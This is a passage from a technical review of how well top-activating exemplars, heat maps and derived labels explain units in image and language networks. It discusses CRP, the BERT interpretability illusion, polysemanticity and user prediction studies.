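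The researcher can also start from the channel's own activations instead of a class. The map shows what activated the channel, whether or not the network used it. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) makes both kinds of map for a network that takes DNA sequences as input, and starts from the activation when the aim is to describe what a unit detects regardless of the output. For a photograph of a bus and a bicycle, a map from a wheel channel's activations could highlight the wheels of both, while a map from the class "bicycle" might highlight only the bicycle's wheels.

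To mask an exemplar, Achtibat and colleagues first crop it to the theoretical receptive field of the channel's most active position. They then compute the CRP map from the channel's activation, smooth it, and black out every pixel where the map is below 40% of its maximum.

Two examples from Achtibat and colleagues show how whole images can mislead. The top images for one channel include a bird with a red dot on its head and a drilling machine throwing off a bright blue spark. The heat maps instead highlight the stripes on the bird's breast and fine, hair-like sparks beside the machine, which share a stripe-like texture. In a footnote, Achtibat and colleagues admit that the dot and the blue spark had distracted them too. For another channel, one exemplar shows a field of flowers, but the map highlights only some red and orange pots near the bottom left corner. The other exemplars also have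 red or orange parts.

The 40% threshold can hide most of what activated a channel. If 100 pixels score 1 each and another 1,000 score 0.3 each, the mask keeps only the first group, which accounts for a quarter of the relevance. Smoothing changes the exact figures, but the mask will still tend to keep a small, intense spot and drop a large, faint region.

Achtibat and colleagues' choice of LRP rules also limits what the map can show. In the first layer, the rules give every input an equal share of the relevance, as in the last column of the table above. A pixel's red, green and blue values therefore receive the same relevance, so the map can highlight a red pot but cannot show that its redness mattered.

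### Examples that mattered to the output

CRP also offers *Relevance Maximization* (RelMax), which chooses exemplars by ranking images by the channel's relevance to a class instead of its activation. As with activations, an image's score can be the maximum or the sum over positions. The sum ranks images in the same order as the mean.

A channel can be very active without affecting the output, because later units may cancel its effect. Suppose the only unit that takes channel 1 as input computes $\max(0,\,a_1-a_2)$, where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the activations of channel 1 and another channel. In photograph A, the activations are 10 and 12, so the unit outputs 0 and channel 1 gets no relevance. In photograph B, they are 6 and 1, so the unit outputs 5. If its relevance is also 5, channel 1 receives 6/5 of that, or 6. Ranking by activation therefore puts A first, while RelMax puts B first.

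Achtibat and colleagues found large differences of this kind in VGG-16. One channel responded most strongly to brightly coloured vehicles and to the coarse texture of bananas and artichokes. On average, it was most relevant for the classes alligator, limousine and crocodile. In the image where it was most relevant, an alligator, it ranked second in its layer by relevance, with 5.1% of the total absolute relevance. In the image that activated it most, an ambulance, it ranked 27th, with 0.8%.

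Another channel's top images by activation included spider's webs and whiskers, which suggests the name "thin white lines". Its top images by relevance mostly showed written characters. Many of these were faint watermarks on photographs from classes such as "safe", "whistle" and "can opener", and the network was using the watermarks as clues to the class. This would be hard to guess from the activation ranking. "Thin white lines" is still a fair description of what activates the channel, since the network also used the channel to recognise the puma's whiskers and the spider's web.

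In a third case, what the channel appears to respond to depends on the ranking. RelMax gives mostly maritime scenes with either the sum or the maximum, as does ranking by summed activation. Ranking by maximum activation gives mostly dogs' legs with long fur. Achtibat and colleagues regard the legs as potentially misleading. The legs are misleading about how the network uses the channel, but they also produce its highest activations, which someone who knew it only as a "sea" channel would fail to predict. Achtibat and colleagues recommend looking at both the relevance-based and activation-based exemplars. In the VGG-16 layers they compared, the average overlap between the two sets was less than 0.3, even when both rankings used sums.

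RelMax depends on relevance measuring what matters to the output, so they also tested this by switching channels off. In a late VGG-16 layer with 512 channels, removing the 14 most relevant channels for each image lowered the predicted class's score by 85% on average. When they removed the least relevant channels first, they had to remove about 508 to get the same drop. This is good evidence that relevance ranks channels sensibly within an image. It is less direct evidence for RelMax, which compares one channel across images, and it does not test the heat maps.

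RelMax also favours photographs that the network classifies confidently, because relevance starts from the class score. *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* (2026) describes the general cause: most common LRP rules approximately normalise how each unit's relevance is divided, but not the amount of relevance at the output. Achtibat and colleagues encountered this bias when they added ImageNet photographs to the probe dataset of a bird classifier. The new photographs rarely ranked near the top until the team divided each image's scores by the total absolute relevance in the layer.

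### A user study with a black border

Achtibat and colleagues tested whether these explanations help people notice that a network is relying on something it shouldn't. They trained two versions of VGG-16. In the first version's training data, a black border appeared only on images from 30 classes, so the network could use it as a shortcut. In the second's, the border appeared on every image, so it didn't help identify the class. Cropping the border out of the study's images lowered the first network's class score by at least 20% and changed the second's by less than 2%.

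They recruited 125 people on Mechanical Turk and randomly assigned 25 to each of five kinds of explanation. Four groups saw ordinary heat maps, with a different established method for each group. The fifth saw CRP maps for the four most relevant channels of one layer, with masked examples from RelMax. For each of 14 explanations, seven from each network, participants answered yes or no to whether the border had affected the prediction. They also rated their confidence and the clarity of the explanations.

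| Explanation | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 51.7% | 77.0% | 70.7% |
| LRP | 56.6% | 74.3% | 71.8% |
| SHAP | 58.3% | 74.2% | 67.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 63.7% | 70.5% | 64.9% |
| CRP with RelMax | 80.9% | 76.1% | 64.1% |

People who saw CRP explanations recognised the border's influence in 89.1% of the cases where it existed and correctly ruled it out in 72.6% of the others. For Grad-CAM, the figures were 74.9% and 52.6%. Guessing would give 50%. Ratings of confidence and clarity did not reliably indicate accuracy, since the most confident group did little better than chance and the most accurate group found its explanations the least clear.

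The lead of 17 percentage points over Grad-CAM is large, but we can't attribute it to the heat maps or to RelMax, because only the CRP group saw a suggested text label for each channel. A captioning program wrote the labels from the masked exemplars, and the researchers edited some of them. If a label mentioned an edge or a frame, a participant could have answered without looking at the pictures. A fairer comparison would give one group the maps alone, another the maps and exemplars, and a third the maps, exemplars and labels.

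The participants also knew in advance which artefact to look for, as Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge. The border always lies along the edge of the image, so knowing where to look gives much of the answer. Someone trying to name an unfamiliar channel has neither advantage.

### Where and what

A mark shows where to look, but the pixels inside it have many properties. Suppose a channel's top exemplars are photographs of zebras, each with a box on the animal's flank. Every box contains stripes, strong contrast between black and white, fur, and part of a zebra. Even if the boxes are in the right place, they don't show which of these the channel responds to and should be named after. More zebra photographs or a more precise mask would not help. Neither would covering the flank, as in the measurement of empirical receptive fields, because that would lower the activation in all four cases.

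To separate the properties, the researcher has to change one while keeping others fixed. Here is what each reading predicts for the channel's activation:

| Edit | Stripes | High contrast | Fur | "Zebra" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recolour the stripes in two similar greys | High | Low | High | High |
| Remove the stripes, leaving plain brown fur | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Replace them with black and white blotches | Low | High | High | Low |
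| Move the striped patch to a photograph of a wall | High | High | High | Low |

Each of the four readings predicts a different pattern, though the results may match none of them. If the activation stays high only when the patch moves to the wall, the channel probably needs both stripes and strong contrast. If it stays high every time, fur is the best of the four readings, and a sensible next step is to paint the same stripes on smooth plastic.

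A pasted patch, like an occluder, may activate the channel through its outline alone. The researcher can test for this by pasting a plain patch of the same shape in the same place.

Achtibat and colleagues compared two first-layer channels of a bird classifier. Both were most active on green, and their activation maps highlighted the same green areas of an image. The researchers then measured the channels' responses to small patches of uniform colour with varying amounts of red and green. Adding red sharply lowered one channel's activation but barely changed the other's. Because red and green light make yellow, the second channel also responds strongly to yellow, and the network used it to recognise yellow feathers.

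In deeper layers, too, channels can be active in the same place for different reasons. In a photograph of a remote control, several VGG-16 channels were active on much the same buttons. Some had exemplars of round buttons, and one had exemplars of keyboards. CRP gave the round-button channels positive relevance for "remote control" and the keyboard channel negative relevance. The exemplars and the relevance signs suggest that the shape and layout of the buttons matter, but confirming this would require a controlled edit.

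Text exemplars often come with highlighted words, which leave the same question open. Suppose a unit in a language model is active on "bank" in "They moored the boat by the bank". The unit could be responding to the word itself, to riversides, or to places in general. To help separate the first two, one can test the unit on the same sentence with "shore" in place of "bank", and on "She phoned the bank", where the word has a different meaning. The highlight may also omit words that contributed to the activation. It usually marks the word at which the unit was active, as an enlarged feature map marks a position in an image, but the network may have used "moored" and "boat" to compute that activation.

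## What the top examples leave out

Suppose that every crop and heat map for channel 20 is accurate, and that its top nine photographs all show spoked wheels. To conclude that channel 20 is the network's wheel channel, a viewer still has to accept four premises:

1. The top examples share a property, in this case a spoked wheel.
2. The same property accounts for the channel's weaker activations.
3. The probe dataset covers the kinds of input that the network meets.
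4. The network uses the channel for that property.

The nine photographs are evidence only for the first premise, and they can't separate properties that always occur together, such as stripes and strong contrast. The other premises need other evidence, and Leavitt and Morcos warn that pictures of single units encourage people to skip gathering it. Viewers come to assume that the picture is typical of the unit, that the unit has a clearly defined function, and that the unit is representative of the whole network.

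### One neuron, three themes

The best-known failure involves the probe dataset. BERT, a language model from 2018, can turn a sentence into a vector of 768 numbers. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) treated each number as a neuron and looked up the sentences that gave it the highest values. They searched 624,712 sentences from four collections: questions from the website Quora, two sets of Wikipedia text, and online novels.

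For neuron 221, the top Quora questions were about the meaning of songs. In one of the Wikipedia sets, the top sentences began with a date and described an event, such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber in September 1940. In the top sentences from the novels, characters took a document out of a briefcase or a walkie-talkie out of a coat. Anyone who saw only one of these lists could easily have named the neuron.

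To find out how common such patterns were, Bolukbasi and colleagues made three kinds of ten-sentence lists. Some contained the top ten sentences for a neuron, some contained the top ten for a random direction (a weighted sum of all 768 numbers with randomly chosen weights), and the rest contained sentences drawn at random from a collection. Two annotators judged each list without knowing whether it came from a ranking or a random draw.

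| Source of the ten sentences | Lists | Both saw a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| Random draw | 29 | 14% | 38% | 48% |

When the annotators found a pattern in a list of ten sentences, it covered an average of 6.8 sentences for neurons, 6.9 for random directions and 5.1 for random draws. Across the four collections, they found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron, so neuron 221 was not unusual.

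### Where the themes come from

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the result mainly to the geometry of BERT's vectors. The four collections lie in different parts of the 768-dimensional space, and a linear classifier could tell them apart with high accuracy. Within each part, sentences about similar things lie close together. The top ten sentences for any direction come from the outer edge of a collection on that side. These sentences are often neighbours, so they tend to share a theme. Another collection's edge lies elsewhere in the space and has different sentences on it.

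For example, the vectors (5, 9) and (5, −9) have the same first coordinate but are 18 apart. If song questions in one collection lie near the first vector and dated events in another lie near the second, ranking each collection by the first coordinate can put song questions at the top of one and dated events at the top of the other, even though the coordinate may represent neither.

To test this explanation, Bolukbasi and colleagues measured how similar a direction's top sentences were to each other and how similar they were to their nearest neighbours in the full space. The two distributions of similarities overlapped more for directions that the annotators had found meaningful (0.026) than for the others (0.010). The difference is statistically significant, but both values are small on a scale that goes up to 1. The test therefore supports the explanation but doesn't show how much of the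 effect the explanation accounts for.

A few unusual sentences also appeared in the top-ten lists of many neurons. The 1% of Quora questions farthest from the rest filled 48% of all top-ten places. One of them, about a line in a rap song, was in the top ten for 56 neurons, and another, asking for similar songs, was in the top ten for 40. Song questions in neuron 221's list are therefore weak evidence about neuron 221 in particular. Checking whether other units have the same exemplars is easy, but displays of single units rarely include this information. The patterns persisted after Bolukbasi and colleagues removed the most distant 10%, so unusual sentences don't fully explain them.

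The annotators themselves contributed too. One found 0.56 patterns per direction and another 1.6.

BERT's neurons still seem to carry some consistent information. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided each collection into five equal groups by a neuron's activation, and checked whether the frequency of a given word or symbol rose or fell steadily from group to group. Within a single collection, this happened for 23% to 30% of the pairs of neuron and word, compared with the 1.7% expected if the groups were in random order. It happened in all four collections for 1.9% of pairs, while random ordering would produce this for about one pair in 13 million. Many of the words were common ones, such as "can", "is" and "are", and a viewer looking for a theme in ten sentences would be unlikely to notice that one of them had become slightly more frequent.

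### Why the random directions matter most

The top sentences for random directions looked coherent as often as those for neurons, so a coherent list is no evidence that a neuron is special. Having several real meanings, one for each kind of text, could explain neuron 221's contradictory themes, but not the coherent lists for random directions. A random direction overlaps slightly with many meaningful ones, but training gave it no function of its own.

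The random draws show that the annotators saw real patterns, because BERT does place similar sentences together. The exemplars reflect how the whole layer arranges its inputs, but the viewer wrongly credits this to one neuron.

With only 25 lists from neurons and 33 from random directions, the true rates could differ by about 20 percentage points in either direction. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, also notes that the 2021 paper reports no confidence intervals. Still, neurons would need a lead much larger than 20 points for a coherent list to be strong evidence.

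There is also some reason to expect image channels to do better than BERT's "neurons", which here are coordinates of a final summary vector. A convolutional network replaces negative values with zero in each channel separately, which makes individual channels special in a way that these coordinates are not. Researchers can test this directly for any layer by drawing random weights for its channels, ranking the same photographs by the weighted sum, and mixing the resulting displays with the real ones before anyone tries to name them.

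Another reply is to use a more varied probe dataset. Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, argue that their study may avoid the illusion for this reason. They took 10,000 prompts from the Pile, which combines code, books, academic writing and other text. Of 50 sets of top prompts, all drew on at least two of the Pile's component collections, and 46 drew on three or more.

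Mixing texts is weaker protection than it seems. If Bolukbasi and colleagues had pooled their four collections, neuron 221 might well have appeared to have a single theme, taken from whichever collection produced the highest activations. They found the contradiction because they ranked the examples in each collection separately, which is the better practice.

Neo and colleagues have a stronger argument because they chose neurons whose outgoing weights match a particular next word, such as "as" or "number". This gave them evidence about what each neuron does before they looked at any prompts. They acknowledge that all of a neuron's top prompts could come from one kind of text, and that they studied only the highest activations.

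### Image channels that change their labels

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, found a similar problem in an image network. They used Network Dissection to name the units of a network trained to classify scenes, once with each of two collections of labelled photographs, ADE20k and Pascal. Of the 123 units they labelled with both, 60 received very different names. These five units show the range of results, with the overlap score in brackets:

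| Unit | Label from ADE20k | Label from Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | plant (0.082) | potted plant (0.194) |
| 435 | runway (0.071) | aeroplane (0.189) |
| 239 | pool table (0.069) | horse (0.171) |
| 257 | tent (0.042) | bus (0.279) |
| 446 | pool table (0.193) | television (0.086) |

The labels for unit 9 agree. Unit 435 may respond to something runways and aeroplanes share, or to scenes that contain both, but it's hard to think of a similar explanation for pool tables and horses. The collections contain different things in different proportions. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of Pascal's photographs and 0.5% of ADE20k's.

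Unit 239 may respond to both pool tables and horses, a possibility that Ramaswamy and colleagues considered. They found that a label from one collection usually scored below Network Dissection's threshold of 0.04 in the other. However, a low score is weak evidence that a unit ignores a concept when the concept is rare. Suppose that horses cover 0.01% of the pixels in a collection and the unit's active regions cover 0.5%. Even if the unit is active on every horse, the overlap can't exceed 0.01 divided by 0.5, or 0.02. Many of the 60 units could therefore respond to two concepts, with each collection revealing only one.

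The choice of image collection also matters when researchers start with a concept and look for the direction that represents it. Ramaswamy and colleagues looked for the directions of 32 concepts, once with each collection. The directions separated images with and without the concept reasonably well within their own collection, but the two directions for the same concept had an average cosine of less than 0.1, where 0 means they are unrelated.

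Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend choosing a probe dataset that resembles the training data, which is good advice for describing what a unit does on familiar inputs. If the network will also process other kinds of images, a researcher has to look at examples from those too.

### Below the top of the range

Nine exemplars from a probe dataset of 50,000 images are 0.018% of the data, and they reveal little about how the unit responds to the rest, as the dispute over AlexNet's butterfly unit showed. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) points out that raters who judge a description against the top inputs never find out whether it also fits inputs that activate the unit more weakly, or whether everything that fits the description activates the unit.

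A unit's top images may not activate it much more strongly than other images do. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* checks for this by comparing each top activation with the unit's median activation over the dataset. For some units the ratio between the two is low even for the highest-ranked images, which suggests that the unit has no clear preference. Naming such a unit from its top nine images makes little sense.

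La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, went further and described the whole range. For each unit in the last layer of ResNet18, an image classifier, they did the following:

1. They sorted all the unit's non-zero activations into five bands with k-means, from weakest to strongest.
2. For each band, they marked the parts of each image where the activation fell within it.
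3. They searched for three labelled concepts, joined by "or", "and" or "and not", whose outlines best matched those parts.

In the weakest band, the best description was usually a union of common colours, such as "black or blue or grey". Untrained networks produced descriptions of this kind in every band, so La Rosa and colleagues treat them as what the search returns when the activations carry no specific information. They call such bands unspecialised and counted them for 128 units in each of two networks:

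| Network | Band 1 (lowest) | Band 2 | Band 3 | Band 4 | Band 5 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 93% | 37% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| DenseNet161 | 5% | 60% | 95% | 30% | 5% |

The DenseNet161 layer allows negative activations, so values close to zero fall in the middle bands. In both networks, the activations near zero are the ones that mostly lack a specific description. This partly justifies showing only top examples, because the weakest activations may have little to explain. But bands 3 and 4 in ResNet18 almost always had a specific description, and a display of top examples leaves them out.

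The middle bands often contain a more general version of what is in the top band. Unit 455 responds to streets at every activation level, but the settings become more specific as activation rises. Weaker activations also tend to cover an object's surroundings, while the strongest fall on the object itself. A name based on the top examples would be too narrow for such a unit, but not completely wrong. By contrast, the descriptions of unit 368's different bands include windmills, closets and amusement parks.

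Earlier research had judged 31% of units polysemantic from their highest activations alone. When La Rosa and colleagues considered all five bands, the figure rose to about 85%. The rise could come simply from counting more bands, even if the lower ones are no more likely to combine unrelated concepts. If each band independently had a 31% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one of five did would be 1 − 0.69⁵, or 84%. The bands of a real unit are not independent, however, and La Rosa and colleagues warn that the judgements are subjective. The descriptions were also loose, with an average overlap of only 0.09 to 0.12 in the top three bands. The 85% figure still means that, at least by this method, a single name rarely covers a unit's whole range.

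One argument for showing top examples is that, for a single image, a stronger activation has a larger effect on the next layer, other things being equal. But over a dataset, a channel that reaches 20 on nine images and 8 on 5,000 may affect far more of the network's answers through the 5,000.

### The least-activating images

The bottom of the ranking can be informative too. In *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) studied neurons in two visual areas of the macaque brain, V1 and V4. They used "digital twins", networks trained to predict each neuron's responses, to rank 1.2 million photographs for every neuron. They then had a language model describe the 15 most-activating and 15 least-activating images separately, using detailed captions.

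They did this for the least-activating images only if the neuron was regularly active, because a neuron that is nearly always silent has nothing to suppress. In regularly active neurons, the least-activating images were about as coherent as the most-activating ones. A complete description of such a neuron would cover both what excites it and what suppresses it, but a display of top images shows only what excites it.

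Lad and colleagues tested the descriptions by generating images from them. In V4, images generated from the suppressive descriptions pushed 98% of the neurons below the fifth percentile of their predicted responses to photographs, compared with 13% for random images given the same adjustments of position, size and angle. In V1, which responds to simpler features such as edges, the figures were 57% and 24%. The difference may be smaller in V1 because what suppresses these neurons is hard to describe in words, or because the image generator rendered it poorly. All these responses are predictions by the digital twins, not recordings from an animal.

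Many channels in image networks output zero for a large share of images, like the silent neurons. A researcher can still rank those images by the channel's value before the network replaces negative numbers with zero. Values of −1 and −50 both become zero, so the order of these images has no effect on the network's output. But the lowest-ranked images would show what lowers the channel's value, which matters when something else in the picture excites it.

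### Units with several meanings

The top examples in the cases so far had something in common, but those for a polysemantic unit may fall into unrelated groups. *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (2023) gives unit 35 in a layer of an image network as an example. Its top 100 images mostly show apples or sports, and a net-like pattern dominates three of them. Other units in the layer combine peacocks with vans, or rolls of toilet paper with the faces of one breed of dog.

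A short list can easily miss one of the groups. Nine images drawn at random from unit 35's top 100 would include none of the three net-like ones about 75% of the time.

When a unit responds to two things and one activates it slightly more strongly, the top nine images show the weaker one less often than a random draw would. Suppose that a channel responds to wheels and to printed text, and that the probe dataset contains 1,000 images of each. Activations are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3 and a mean of 10 for wheels and 7 for text. About 500 wheel images and 159 text images exceed an activation of 10, so text makes up 24% of this group. An image needs an activation of just over 17 to reach the top nine, which contain 8.6 wheel images and 0.4 text images on average. About 70% of the time, all nine show wheels, and the viewer will call it a wheel channel because nothing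 in the display suggests that it also responds to text.

Showing more of the top images helps, but only gradually. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025), which describes features in language models, instead samples texts from a range of high percentiles. In the example above, a sample of images with activations around 10 would very probably include some text images.

### Splitting the examples

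Once a sample includes both meanings, the researcher can separate them by clustering. *Disentangling Neuron Representations* clusters the activation vectors of the top 100 images. It first merges similar images until the remaining groups are more than a set distance apart. K-means then sorts the images into that number of clusters, and each cluster yields a new direction in the layer. For unit 35, ranking images by the new directions separated apples from sports.

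The number of meanings depends on the chosen distance. Unit 35 has three clusters at a distance of 15, but two at any distance between about 16 and 28. The researcher therefore partly decides whether the net-like pattern counts as a separate meaning.

The clusters also depend on what is compared. PRISM and *NeuronScope* (2026), which applies the idea to a neuron in a Llama language model, use a separate model to represent the meaning of each text and group texts with similar meanings. These groups may reflect how the separate model measures similarity more than how the unit behaves. For example, a channel that responds to round outlines might have clocks, plates and wheels among its top images. Clustering them by subject would give the channel three meanings, although "round outline" covers all three.

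Two other methods examine how the unit's inputs produced its activation. As in LRP, an input's contribution is its activation multiplied by its weight. If a photograph of a dog gives the contributions (6, 1, 0) and a photograph of a violin gives (0, 1, 6), both add up to 7, but the largest contribution comes from a different input in each. If photographs of a clock and a wheel both give (0, 7, 0), the unit cannot distinguish them, and they belong in the same cluster however different they look.

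*Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings* (2024) clusters a language-model neuron's top examples by these products. *DUNE* (2026) similarly groups activations by the units in the previous layer that caused them, and builds separate weights for each group. Its example is a unit that responds to dogs, violins and oceans. This approach fits the purpose better than clustering by appearance, but it can still split a single meaning if the network recognises the same thing in two ways, for example a dog by its face in one photograph and by its fur in another.

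After a split, coherent top images for each new direction are only weak evidence for the split. The BERT experiment shows that random directions can have coherent top examples too. The new directions also came from averaging similar images, so they are likely to rank more images of the same kind highly.

### Whether readable units matter

Even a unit with an accurate name may have little effect on the network's answers. Much of the evidence concerns *class selectivity*, which measures how much a unit's activation varies between classes of input. Researchers often test a unit's importance by *ablation*, which means setting its activation to zero and measuring how much worse the network does.

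Leavitt and Morcos review mixed results on whether selective units matter more to a network than other units. In experiments that Morcos and others published in 2018, highly selective units were no more important than units with a confusing mixture of responses, and perhaps less so. Networks with more selective units also did no better on new images. A second group confirmed this for single units, but found that selectivity helped slightly when they removed many units at once. In language models, removing units that were selective for linguistic features did more damage than removing less selective ones. But removing a well-known "sentiment neuron" hardly affected its network's ability to recognise sentiment.

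Redundancy could explain some of the weak effects, because other units may carry the same information. Ablation also can't show whether the network needed to develop selective units at all, because the rest of the network learned its weights with the unit in place. Leavitt and Morcos addressed this in a separate study by penalising class selectivity during training. They found that networks could do largely without it and sometimes performed better with less of it. In follow-up work, less selective networks were also more robust to corrupted images.

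These results undermine the assumption that selective units are the most important ones. They are weaker evidence against explaining units by example, because a unit can be easy to name without being selective for a class. A wheel channel is easy to name, but it responds to cars, buses and bicycles, so its class selectivity may be low and the penalty would not necessarily remove it.

Removing a unit that is essential for one class may also barely change overall accuracy. In a network with 1,000 equally common classes, misclassifying every Monarch butterfly would lower accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. Leavitt and Morcos propose a more specific test that doesn't depend on anyone finding the exemplars convincing. If the network relies on single units that respond to curves, removing them should reduce accuracy on round objects, and removing units that are more selective for curves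 should reduce it more. If the network relies more on patterns spread over many units, removing a direction that represents curves across those units should reduce that accuracy more than removing any one of the units.

### What the extremes leave open

Knowing exactly which image activates a unit most would not be enough to tell how the unit responds to other images. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) proved this in *Don't trust your eyes* for a viewer who knows more than any display provides. This viewer knows which of all possible images activate the unit most and least, as well as both activation values, and must predict the activation $f(x)$ for any other image $x$.

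One option is to ignore the images and always guess the midpoint between the two values. That guess is never off by more than half the range. Geirhos and colleagues showed that no method can guarantee anything better for neural networks in general. Whatever rule *D* the viewer uses to turn the two images and their values into predictions, there is a unit with exactly the same extremes for which

$$\max_x\,|f(x)-D(x)|\;\ge\;\frac{f_{\max}-f_{\min}}{2}$$

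The viewer may not be able to tell whether a new image's activation will be closer to the highest or the lowest value.

A unit with just two inputs, each between 0 and 1, shows why. Let

$$f(x_1,x_2)=a\,x_1+(1-a)\,x_2$$

with *a* somewhere between 0 and 1. Whatever *a* is, the activation is highest at (1, 1), where it equals 1, and lowest at (0, 0), where it equals 0. At (1, 0) it equals *a*, which could be 0.01 or 0.99. If $x_1$ measures how round something is and $x_2$ how red, the top example is round and red in both cases, but one unit cares almost entirely about colour and the other about shape. This unit is far simpler than anything in a real network, and knowing that it is linear does not help.

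Geirhos and colleagues also looked for assumptions that would make a unit's activation on a new image predictable. It can be predicted exactly if the unit is constant, or if it is linear and has only one input. If the activation is known to change only slowly between similar images, it is also possible to tell whether the new activation is closer to the unit's maximum or minimum. Researchers normally can't assume any of this about a hidden unit. Networks can also be made to show misleading examples.

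The theorem concerns two extreme inputs, whereas a display may contain dozens of examples. More examples fix the unit's value at more points, but without further assumptions they leave it open everywhere else. But the guarantee fails if the prediction is badly wrong for even one input, and that input could be a pattern of static that no camera would produce. The theorem therefore allows for a unit whose response to ordinary photographs is easy to predict from its top examples. Only experiments can show whether real units are like that.

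## How well exemplars and the names drawn from them predict a unit

Someone who understands a unit should be able to predict how it responds to inputs they haven't seen. In a prediction test, the researcher shows a viewer some exemplars, asks for predictions on new inputs, and compares these with the network's recorded activations. This demands more of viewers than ACE's intruder test or the decoy test on Qwen's clusters, in which they only had to recognise a coherent set.

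Many studies still ask people for an opinion instead. In the user study for *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, participants spent about two hours looking at exemplars and answering "Yes", "Maybe" or "No" to whether each feature was interpretable. The annotators who read BERT's sentences found patterns in most of the lists for random directions, so a "Yes" is weak evidence that the participant has understood the unit.

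### Choosing between two photographs

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better Than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues ran the first such test for channels in the middle of a network. They used Inception V1, an image classifier also known as GoogLeNet, and scored each image by the mean of the channel's feature map. Participants saw two new photographs in the centre of the screen, one that activated the channel strongly and one that activated it very weakly. They had to pick the strongly activating one, using reference images at the sides. They also rated their confidence, and learned after each choice whether they had been right.

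The references were either real photographs or synthetic images optimised for the channel. The first experiment had ten participants, all familiar with convolutional networks, and covered 45 channels. The second had 23 participants, 13 of them laypeople, and covered 80 channels.

| Reference images | Natural | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment: nine most-activating and nine least-activating | 92% | 82% |
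| Second experiment: nine most-activating and nine least-activating | 91% | 72% |
| Second experiment: one most-activating | 73% | 65% |

Guessing would give 50%. If people know the answer in a share *q* of trials and guess in the rest, their accuracy is

$$q+\frac{1-q}{2}$$

An accuracy of 92% then corresponds to knowing the answer in 84% of trials, and 73% corresponds to 46%. Without any references, participants in the first experiment were close to chance, so they could infer little from the two photographs alone.

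Borowski and colleagues intended the natural images as a simple baseline for the synthetic ones, but people did better with natural images in every version of the test. In the first experiment, they were also more confident with natural images, and their correct answers were about 3.7 seconds faster. Testing people on new photographs may favor natural references, but photographs are what the network normally receives, so an explanation should help people predict how a unit responds to them.

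Participants were more accurate when they saw nine reference images instead of one, and when they also saw the least-activating images. Both changes helped more with natural images than with synthetic ones. Three participants said the least-activating images were important to their decisions. Borowski and colleagues measured each channel before the network replaces negative values with zero, so the least-activating images show what lowers the channel's value.

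Experts did no better than laypeople, although a study of 23 people could easily miss a small difference. Participants did only slightly better on channels chosen for being easy to interpret than on random ones, and the difference was not statistically significant. The easy channels tended to have references with clear shapes or parts of objects. On some other channels, Borowski and colleagues were surprised that participants had found the right answer and couldn't explain how they had done it.

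They designed the test to get the best possible performance, so 92% is closer to an upper bound than to a typical figure. The weakly activating photograph always came from the 20 lowest of 50,000. The strongly activating one came from ranks 91 to 110, because of a small bug they report in a footnote. If the channel responds to spoked wheels and the choice is between a bicycle and an empty sky, a viewer who thinks it responds to vehicles, streets, metal or anything round will also pick the bicycle. To tell these names apart, the test would have to include a car with plain hubcaps, a round clock and an empty street.

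### Predicting the effect of an occluder

Photographs of dogs usually show eyes, fur and a face together, so a viewer can recognise the photographs that strongly activate a unit without knowing which of these features it responds to. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested for this knowledge by asking people to predict the effect of covering part of an image. They made two copies of a strongly activating photograph and covered part of each with a 90 × 90 square of uniform colour. They placed one square where it lowered the activation most and the other where it left the activation highest. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more.

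The units were channels from nine layers of Inception V1. Zimmermann and colleagues had 50 crowd workers for each of five kinds of reference, after excluding people who failed attention checks or other criteria. The two first authors also took the test as experts.

| Reference images | Crowd workers | Two experts |
|---|---|---|
| Nine synthetic images | 67% | 69% |
| Nine natural images | 67% | 73% |
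| Five natural and four synthetic | 67% | 68% |
| Natural images, blurred outside the most important patch | 66% | 70% |
| None | 60% | 62% |

The natural exemplars raised the crowd workers' accuracy by only seven percentage points. The synthetic images did no better, although people often recommend them because they are supposed to isolate what causes an activation.

People reached 60% without references because the part of an image that matters to a unit is often the part that stands out. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered would have given 63%, and so would always choosing the copy whose square covered the more uniform area. Viewers with nine exemplars therefore did only about four points better than these rules, which use no information about the unit.

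The blurred references showed people where to look in each exemplar, as heat maps and masks do, but accuracy did not improve. As with the marked zebras, knowing where to look isn't enough to determine what the unit responds to.

Zimmermann and colleagues treat the ability to predict an intervention's effect as a sign of causal understanding, and by that standard the exemplars provided very little understanding. The test was limited, though, because a square of fixed size may cover only part of what drives the unit, and in some trials the two copies differed little in activation. Accuracy tended to be higher when the difference was larger. Accuracy also varied a lot between units. It was high for a few, near or just above chance for most, and clearly below chance for one.

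*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a version of this experiment on VGG16, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. The experiment compared groups shown different kinds of synthetic image with a group shown no reference images. No group saw natural exemplars, so the results can't show whether they help more in newer architectures.

### Larger networks and harder questions

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) used the two-photograph task to test whether larger networks have clearer units, as they might if they have more room to give each feature its own unit. The nine networks tested ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some had learned from about a million ImageNet photographs, others from 400 million images with captions. More than 1,900 people took part, and about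 30 judged each of the 767 units.

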